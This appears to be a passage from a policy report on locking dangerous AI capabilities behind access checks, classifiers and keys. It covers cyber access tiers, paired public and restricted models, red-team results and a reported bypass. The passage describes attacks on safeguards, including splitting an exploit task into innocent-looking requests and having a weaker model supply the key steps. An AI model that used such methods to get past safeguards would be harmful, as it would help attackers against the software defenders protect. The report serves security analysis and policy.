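If each machine had a 1% chance of leaking (an invented figure), 50 machines would have about a 40% chance of at least one leak. The real figure is unknown and would depend heavily on who could physically reach the machines.

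The agency could make physical attacks much harder by keeping the machines in its own guarded building and letting laboratories send in their questions. The laboratories would then be using a served model and would no longer need a copy of the module.

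## Access checks on models that developers run themselves

Developers routinely use permissions to control which skills each user can access on models they host, so there is evidence from real customers as well as experiments.

### One request through the system

Suppose a security tester at a bank wants a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a program on the bank's own servers. She needs to know whether the flaw is serious enough to fix tonight. A thief could ask for the same exploit in the same words. If the bank uses Anthropic's models, her request goes through roughly these steps:

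1. The bank applies for access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows government photo ID. To get help with writing exploits, the bank also has to show that it has a genuine testing team, for example with professional certificates or a redacted test report.
2. An administrator at the bank assigns the permission to one workspace and adds the tester to it. Colleagues outside that workspace keep the ordinary safeguards.
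3. The tester sends her request. A probe reads the model's internal values as it works and flags any conversation that seems related to cybersecurity, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models explains.
4. A classifier reads the flagged conversation, including what the model writes. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the server blocks the exchange.
5. If the tester had no permission, the server would usually hand her request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell her so. With the permission, the server applies looser rules and the stronger model answers.
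6. The server normally keeps the conversation for 30 days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that this helps the company find attacks spread over many requests, and that it logs every occasion on which a person looks at the data.
7. If the bank's activity breaks the rules, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the permission.

The permission changes how the server handles a flagged request but doesn't change the model. It covers one subject at a time, so the tester's permission loosens the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves those on biology in place. Some requests, including help with extortion or with destroying data on a large scale, stay off limits to everyone.

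Keeping the permission outside the conversation matters because a model is bad at judging credentials. Anthropic found that its September model was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

### Who gets access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies whose software much of the world depends on, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and adds more than 40 other organisations. In June the company extended the project to about 150 more, based in over 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates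 that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

About 200 organisations is very few compared with the need. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October 2026 it opened applications for three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users |
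|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

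Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed those reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Existing Glasswing members received Specialized Access to current models without a new review. Of these arrangements, Specialized Access comes closest to a key held by a public authority, but Anthropic describes collaboration rather than a government veto, and the company still controls access.

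An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also gives reasons for turning an organisation away. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm who the applicant is, whether someone might divert the capability, and whether local law could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A private company is therefore judging foreign legal systems and armed forces, as governments usually do when they license exports.

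OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added levels for people willing to prove more about their work. The programme admits far more people than Glasswing did. SecurityBrief US reported plans to expand it from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Companies apply through a form that asks how they intend to use the access, and OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract.

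OpenAI's highest levels unlock GPT-5.4-Cyber, a separate version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions and further training for defensive security work. SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI also gave it to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and to the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation. OpenAI appears to have made a separate version of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as well. A comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a cybersecurity score for "GPT-6 Cyber" in the column that otherwise holds Astra's results.

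For biology, OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, and Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program. In June, Anthropic announced plans to start by giving a small number of researchers the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed and its cybersecurity safeguards still on. The vaccine laboratory from the earlier example could then use it to study surface proteins without also getting help to break into computers.

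Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, so a security firm's competitive position depends partly on its access to models. A firm that waits months for approval may lose customers to one that was approved sooner.

### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same way on 1 September, and a third pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, by mid-November. Anthropic confirms that the two September versions have identical weights.

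In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models had to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, in an environment without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131. When testers ran Fable 5.1, the public version, on cybersecurity tasks, the classifiers consistently intervened and Opus 4.8 took over, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered.

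Outside the restricted subjects, the public version loses very little capability. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. That is an impressive result on the second test for a lock, which is whether it leaves the rest of the model intact. The locks inside the weights rarely did as well, because they had to separate subjects that overlap in the network, whereas a classifier only has to recognise the subject of a conversation.

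Anthropic also shares part of the restricted capability without giving direct access to it. Its product Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers on its Enterprise plan could run these scans with Mythos 5. Those customers get the model's help finding flaws but can't give it other tasks. Similarly, a security firm's staff may use the model for a client if Anthropic approves the service, but the client may not write prompts or see the raw output.

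### How well the classifiers hold

A model's training is a weak barrier by itself. Anthropic tested its September model without classifiers on harmful requests in 16 areas, including illegal drugs and violence. Through the programming interface, 94.67% of its responses were harmless, so about one in 19 was not. Safety instructions in the chat website's system prompt raised the harmless share to 99.53%. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failed answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

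Classifiers are much harder to get past. Before the June release, outside testers seeking a bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, a technique that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none. One of Anthropic's partners tried harmful cybersecurity requests both directly and with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic concedes that probably nobody can rule out such techniques completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

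Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal bypass and no complete exploit using Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could have used as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones.

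Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures. One was a permitted repair. In the other ten, the testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 the target or the goal. Four of these attempts produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, though it doesn't present this as a measured result.

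This is the patient adversary that Wybitul described. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time is unlikely to detect him, since no single conversation contains anything wrong. The developer could still catch him if stored records show that one account has asked for all the pieces. He would be harder to spot if he spread the work over several accounts and several companies' models.

Anthropic published all of these results and hired several of the testers. These results are the best measurements available of this kind of lock, but most come from short tests by people the company chose, and an intelligence service could spend far more than 74 hours on an attack.

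### How often legitimate users are turned away

A classifier gives each conversation something like a score for danger, and the developer sets the threshold at which the server intervenes. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also more innocent users. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier can make only requests that were unlikely to do harm anyway.

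Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the company meant to divert, so it isn't an error rate. It also averages over all users, including people who want help with spreadsheets. A biologist's requests would have been diverted much more often, because Fable 5 at first passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

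Even if a classifier intervenes in only a small share of sessions, almost all the users it stops can be innocent. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker (an invented figure), and the classifier catches every attacker but intervenes in 5% of sessions. Of every 10,000 sessions, it will stop 500, 499 of them from people who meant no harm. This is a good reason to pass flagged requests to a weaker model instead of closing accounts. It is also the strongest practical argument for permissions, because even a better classifier can't tell a bank's security tester from a thief when both type the same sentence.

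Anthropic has since reduced mistaken blocks. In August 2026 it changed the biology safeguards, mostly to help people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5. The model's own refusals are a minor problem by comparison. In tests without the classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless but sensitive requests on the chat website and none through the programming interface.

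Anthropic warns approved users that the safeguards may still block work that their access level allows. That could be a serious failure for a security team responding to an attack, and Anthropic has not quantified the risk.

### The reported bypass of Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws that the safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The report reached the US government, which placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

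Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed its importance. When it tested other models on the same flaws, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found them. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concludes that the technique reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin and revealed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

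The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced against a harder target, since a test on easy flaws can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

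The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The danger is probably smaller than that suggests. According to Anthropic, the answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and an account that triggers a classifier 99 times is easy to notice.

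Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. By September it had decided to let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs. A request that would have counted as a bypass in June could be an approved use three months later. Counts of bypasses are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules that applied at the time.

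A separate dispute in June was about what counts as a bypass. A security researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not get past the classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Both could be right, because a prompt may overcome the model's trained refusals without producing anything the classifiers are meant to block.

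Partly to settle such arguments, Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. An agreed scale would help a government that has to decide overnight whether to shut a model down, but the companies writing this one also sell the models or the computing that runs them.

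### Changing the lock, and losing it

Less than three weeks passed between the order against Fable 5 and the release of the improved classifier. Anthropic could move that fast because the classifier is a separate model that runs beside the main one. Anthropic trained a replacement and installed it on the servers, which gave every user the new safeguard at once.

Withdrawing access is just as simple. If a company on one of Anthropic's two higher levels exceeds its limit on users, all of its workspaces lose the permission until it is back within the limit. Misuse of a valid permission is harder to notice. A thief with the tester's login looks like the tester, so Anthropic requires login methods that resist phishing and is phasing out long-lived access keys. For the higher levels, organisations also have to declare that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use, but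 a careless company can make a false declaration and face no consequences until something goes wrong.

Monitoring also depends on whoever runs the servers. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet let people review conversations flagged by automated checks, although Anthropic's programme normally requires such reviews. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if they already have an exemption from the rules on keeping data. The exemption better protects their privacy, but it makes Anthropic less likely to find an attack spread over many conversations. Anthropic plans to solve this by running automated checks on records that stay in the customer's own storage.

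Because Fable and Mythos are the same file, anyone who stole the public model would also have the restricted one. The probe and the classifiers are separate from the weights, so the thief could run the model without them, much as Anthropic does when it measures what the model can do. Only the refusal training would remain, and that is easy to undo. Publishing the weights would have the same result.

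Paired releases somewhat increase the risk of theft, because every machine that serves the general public must hold the file with the dangerous capability. A developer could reduce this risk with removable modules like those in GRAM. The public's servers would hold only the general model, and a smaller, better guarded group of machines would hold the cybersecurity and virology modules for approved users. A theft from the public servers would then yield much less, if the separation works in models of this size, which nobody has yet shown.

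## Why a capability is harder to keep than a secret

Even if nobody steals a locked model, another developer can train a different model with the same skill. A nuclear launch code is random, so outsiders can't work it out through research, and its owner can replace it if it leaks. The ability to find flaws in software, however, comes from patterns in how people write programs. Anyone with enough data, computing power and expertise can train another model to learn those patterns, and nobody can change them after a leak.

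### How quickly other developers catch up

Most of the evidence comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Evaluators test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

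Others have made similar measurements. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluates Chinese models as they appear (CAISI 2026). The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of overall ability, and its *Open-weight models* collects its findings on the lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a hacking version of that index to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

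| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 on average |
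| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, but Epoch AI's later estimate of the overall lag was slightly longer than the three months it gave in October 2025.

An average score can also hide the skill that matters most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model, from Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious thing an exploit can do. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

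Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about a month after Kimi K3 came out. The company reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*. CAISI scored Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in April, at 57.2%, according to Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Z.ai's figure is self-reported, but its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the government testers'. Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 good enough at hacking to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

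*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated attempts. It concludes that, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, comparable models had arrived without meaningful protection. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone who has the weights can remove refusal training anyway.

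Other closed developers caught up even faster. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not confined to one family of models. A government that held only the key to Anthropic's model would therefore have needed one for OpenAI's almost immediately.

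Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals in two simulated networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives at $17 to $46 per attempt, while a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73% at $2 to $3. The performance gap was larger in the harder network, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

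### Copying a model through its answers

A rival that has an account but not the weights can also try to copy a served model by distillation. It sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones.

Access checks give some protection, because a rival can only copy the answers it receives. Someone distilling the public version of Anthropic's model would get its help with ordinary programming, but requests for exploits would mostly get answers from the older, weaker model. An approved customer could collect the restricted answers, which is one reason to keep records and limit the number of users. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. That would fit, since a copy should be weakest where the original refused to help, but the weakness doesn't prove that Moonshot AI copied anything.

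The importance of distillation is disputed. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Z.ai, one of these developers, attributes its gains to reinforcement learning with more computing power and a wider range of practice tasks. A rival can't copy these tasks, or the systems for running them at scale, from a chatbot's answers, but American data companies sell such tasks to Chinese developers. The article also cites research on simple ways to extract a model's reasoning, which would make copying easier, and asks why American companies haven't blocked these methods.

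Outsiders can't settle this without seeing Z.ai's training data. If Interconnects is right, tighter control of served models would slow rivals only a little.

### Teaching the skill again, or assembling it from parts

Someone who can't build a model from scratch can download a general one and teach it the missing subject. Data filtering makes this harder but can't prevent it. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 only by further training the base model it had used for GLM-5.2, and it reports that the new model more than doubled the earlier one's scores on tests of writing exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. A small group without Z.ai's staff, training tasks and computers would probably need longer.

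An attacker can also combine answers that a locked model will give with the work of a weaker model, as Trajectory Labs did when it tested Fable 5.1. The weaker model can do more of the work as open-weight models improve. If it can do eight of a project's ten steps, the attacker needs only two answers from the locked model, and two innocent-looking questions are much harder to detect than ten.

### One skill for attack and defence

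A launch code has only one use, so a government can lock it away without depriving anyone else. Hacking skill is harder to lock away because defenders need it too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has AI models search its code for security bugs. The models have to write a small test that triggers each bug, so that engineers don't waste time on false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes these tests as the main advance over its earlier experiments. An attacker who wants to exploit the same bug also starts by triggering it.

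A model can also become good at hacking when nobody is aiming for it. According to Mosk, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater independence. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up training. A developer who only wants a better programming assistant may therefore produce a model that a government would want to lock.

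Defensive work also gives attackers information. When a software maker publishes a fix, the changed lines show where the flaw was, and users stay exposed until they install the update. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and the model built eight working exploits by itself. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without having the source code. Each of these attacks took over the machine from an ordinary account.

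Open-weight models can now also turn published security fixes into working attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing per release. In the attack they describe, loading a web page could let the attacker read the user's files and steal saved passwords. Locking the best model may help Mozilla find a flaw first, but Mozilla then has to deliver the fix before someone uses an open-weight model to turn it into an attack.

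### A finished model can become more capable

A launch code stays the same until somebody changes it, but people can get more out of a model without changing its weights. Researchers measure what a model can do by its time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a human expert one hour. When Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks, the model's time horizon was 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

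Better supporting software also helps. Mozilla first asked older models to read risky code and report problems, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. It later built software that split the search among many machines, discarded duplicates and let newer models run tests. Results improved, and Mozilla credits both the better models and the better software.

A government may test a model and correctly find nothing worth locking, but that finding may no longer hold a year later. If the weights are public by then, it will be too late to add a lock.

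### How long protection lasts

A simple model shows how these routes combine. Let *T* be the time from the day a developer finishes a model until people without permission have an equivalent capability:

*T* = min(*T*(theft), *T*(relearning), *T*(rival))

*T*(theft) is the time until someone steals or leaks the restricted weights or the key. *T*(relearning) is the time until an outsider teaches the skill to an existing open-weight model, and *T*(rival) is the time until another developer publishes a model with the skill. Distillation can shorten the last two. The formula takes the minimum of the three because an attacker needs only one route.

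Suppose a government reviews each new model for 30 days, and assume that:

- a rival publishes an equivalent open-weight model 180 days after the developer finishes its own
- nobody steals the model or relearns the skill before then
- defenders get access only after the review
- the review doesn't slow the rival down

Protection then lasts 180 days, and the 30-day review leaves defenders 150 of them. If a thief gets the weights on day 90, defenders have only 60 days, and the review has taken a third of the lead instead of a sixth. Letting defenders start during the review would give them back the 30 days in either case.

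The measured lags of four to eight months run from one public release to another, so counting them from the day the developer finishes its model is a simplification. The result also depends on how the rival catches up. If it mainly copies the new model's answers, it can't start until the model is available, and the review delays both sides equally. However, Interconnects argues that American companies test for months before release while Chinese developers keep improving their models and release them within days. The White House's voluntary reviews don't cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

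Uncertainty about how long each route takes shortens the expected protection. Suppose each of the three routes is equally likely to take four, six or eight months, independently of the others. Each takes six months on average, but the fastest of the three takes about 4.7 months on average, because only one has to be quick.

Good security also achieves less when a rival will soon catch up anyway. If the chance of theft is 3% each month (an invented figure) and a rival catches up after six months, protection lasts about five and a half months on average, so preventing theft completely would add only about two weeks. If the rival needed five years, protection would last about 28 months on average, and preventing theft would add about 32 more. Expensive protection for the weights is therefore worth much more for a capability that is hard to reproduce.

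The model treats a capability as something outsiders either have or lack, but the leading AI models keep improving too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took the newer one 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the other, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error made the attack easier than AISI intended.

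By the time open-weight models reach the level of April's restricted models, the best closed models may be well ahead again. A government that wanted to keep hacking skill from the public would have to keep restricting newer models. It could stay a few months ahead of the public, but it couldn't keep any particular level of skill to itself for long.

### What defenders did with the head start

A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix bugs. Mozilla offers the most detailed account. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the high-severity bugs. Around this time, AI models found one bug that had been in the code for 15 years and another that had been there for 20.

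Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found about 300 of them, counting those from other Firefox releases. The rest came from outside reports, other AI models and older methods. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes working long days to keep up. Other projects would need enough engineers to handle a similar number of reports.

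Some of this would have happened without restricted access. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. Fourteen were high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025. An attacker usually has to combine several such bugs to take over a computer, but Mozilla treats each one as exploitable to be safe.

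Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mosk notes that the partners reached this number within a month of the launch, when most of the flaws were not yet public. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software maker fixes it and users install the update.

Mosk studied what happened next, using public records of software flaws. He compared 13 large American firms in the project with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures, reporting about 36 more flaws per firm per month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

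That fall doesn't show that fewer attacks took place. In a comparison with large firms outside China, Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, and a share can fall simply because the total has grown. The results do fit his explanation that defenders found many flaws before attackers did. They are also harder to interpret because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. According to a summary of the study reproduced by Mediafax, the increase in disclosures was only about 40% when compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms.

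Restricted access puts defenders who don't get it at a disadvantage. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software makers, couldn't use Mythos Preview. Mosk found that after the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some code that the restricted model hadn't reached therefore got more human attention.

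Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who heads the research organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points support giving hospitals a head start, but they would lose it under a scheme that made them wait for permission.

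Defensive gains last longest when they come from changes that remove a whole class of attack. Mozilla redesigned part of Firefox to block one way of escaping the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious web pages. AI models later tried that route many times and failed, according to Mozilla's records. Defenders lose their lead in finding individual bugs once attackers catch up, but a change like this can keep working even after attackers have the same models.

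### Capabilities that may take longer to reproduce

Hacking is unusually easy for a model to practise. Anyone can download software, have a model attack it thousands of times and use a program to check whether each attack worked. Virology gives much slower feedback. An experiment can take days or weeks and needs trained people and controlled materials, and some of the practical knowledge isn't written down.

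AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its results on hacking, so the lag in virology could be longer. A lock on such a capability might last for years, which would make protecting the weights from theft much more important.

However, models have already learned much of what is written down. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, working out why an experiment failed, and answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, where they beat the expert baseline by up to 60%. AISI also reports that models can increasingly help someone during laboratory work. These results suggest that much of the remaining difficulty in making a virus lies in equipment, materials and manual skill, which a lock on the model doesn't control, though they don't show that a beginner with a model could make one.

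### What happened to nuclear design secrets

Governments have tried to keep a reproducible skill secret before. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working alone. The United States guarded this knowledge with security clearances, secure laboratories and severe penalties, which is far more protection than any AI company has had. The designs still spread in several ways.

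Nuclear weapons first spread through theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed design information to the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949, four years after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown the world that such weapons worked. The hydrogen bomb, which is much harder to design, then spread through rival development. The United States tested one in 1952, the Soviet Union in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. Historians still debate how much some of these programmes were helped by spies or hints, but scientists in the later ones did much of the work themselves.

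In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to test how much people could rediscover from public sources. It asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secret documents to design a nuclear bomb. Within about three years they produced a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible. Experienced weapons designers helped by telling them how their proposed tests would have turned out, and nobody built the bomb.

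The journalist Howard Morland pieced together the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified publications, factory visits and the answers people were permitted to give him in interviews. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing his article, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test. Secrecy delayed the spread of these weapons somewhat, and many details are still secret, but the most important barrier has been getting the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and satellites can often detect. Treaties and alliances have also led many capable countries not to try.

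Training a leading AI model has a similar bottleneck, since it takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. But a finished model is easy to copy, and running it takes far less equipment than training it. Someone with a correct bomb design still has to obtain plutonium, whereas someone who downloads a capable open-weight model can run it the same day on rented computers.

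## Keeping the key, and what encryption escrow and nuclear weapons show

Even a lock that protects a capability for only a few months needs someone to keep its key. Governments have experience with keeping keys for encrypted telephones and nuclear weapons, and much of it is discouraging.

### The life of a key

A health agency that wants to be the only holder of the key to a virology model has a problem from the start, because the developer also has the key or the capability it unlocks. The developer of a Tiered Language Model needs the list of swaps throughout training, and the developer of a model with removable modules trains the virology module. Even if the agency generates a decryption key on its own equipment, the developer had the readable weights before they were encrypted. The agency can be the sole holder only if the developer destroys its copies, and nobody can prove that no copies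 remain.

Some keys are easier to store securely than others. Banks keep their most valuable keys in tamper-resistant devices that use a key internally and never reveal it. An official sends the device a document, for instance, and gets back a signature. The agency could sign permissions or chip licences this way without the signing key leaving the device. But a laboratory that runs a tiered model on its own computers needs the list of swaps or the rearranged weights, so that kind of key has to leave storage to be useful, as does a removable module.

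Each time the agency releases a key, it should record who asked, who approved the request and why. The officials who approve requests shouldn't be able to edit that record. If the developer hosts the model, it can also record the questions and answers. If a laboratory runs the model itself, the agency knows only that it released the key, unless the approved software keeps its own log.

The agency will eventually have to replace the key, perhaps because an employee leaves or a laptop goes missing. But if the model is open-weight, issuing a new key doesn't withdraw the old one, which still unlocks every copy people have already downloaded.

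| Lock | What leaks | Can the key-holder withdraw it? |
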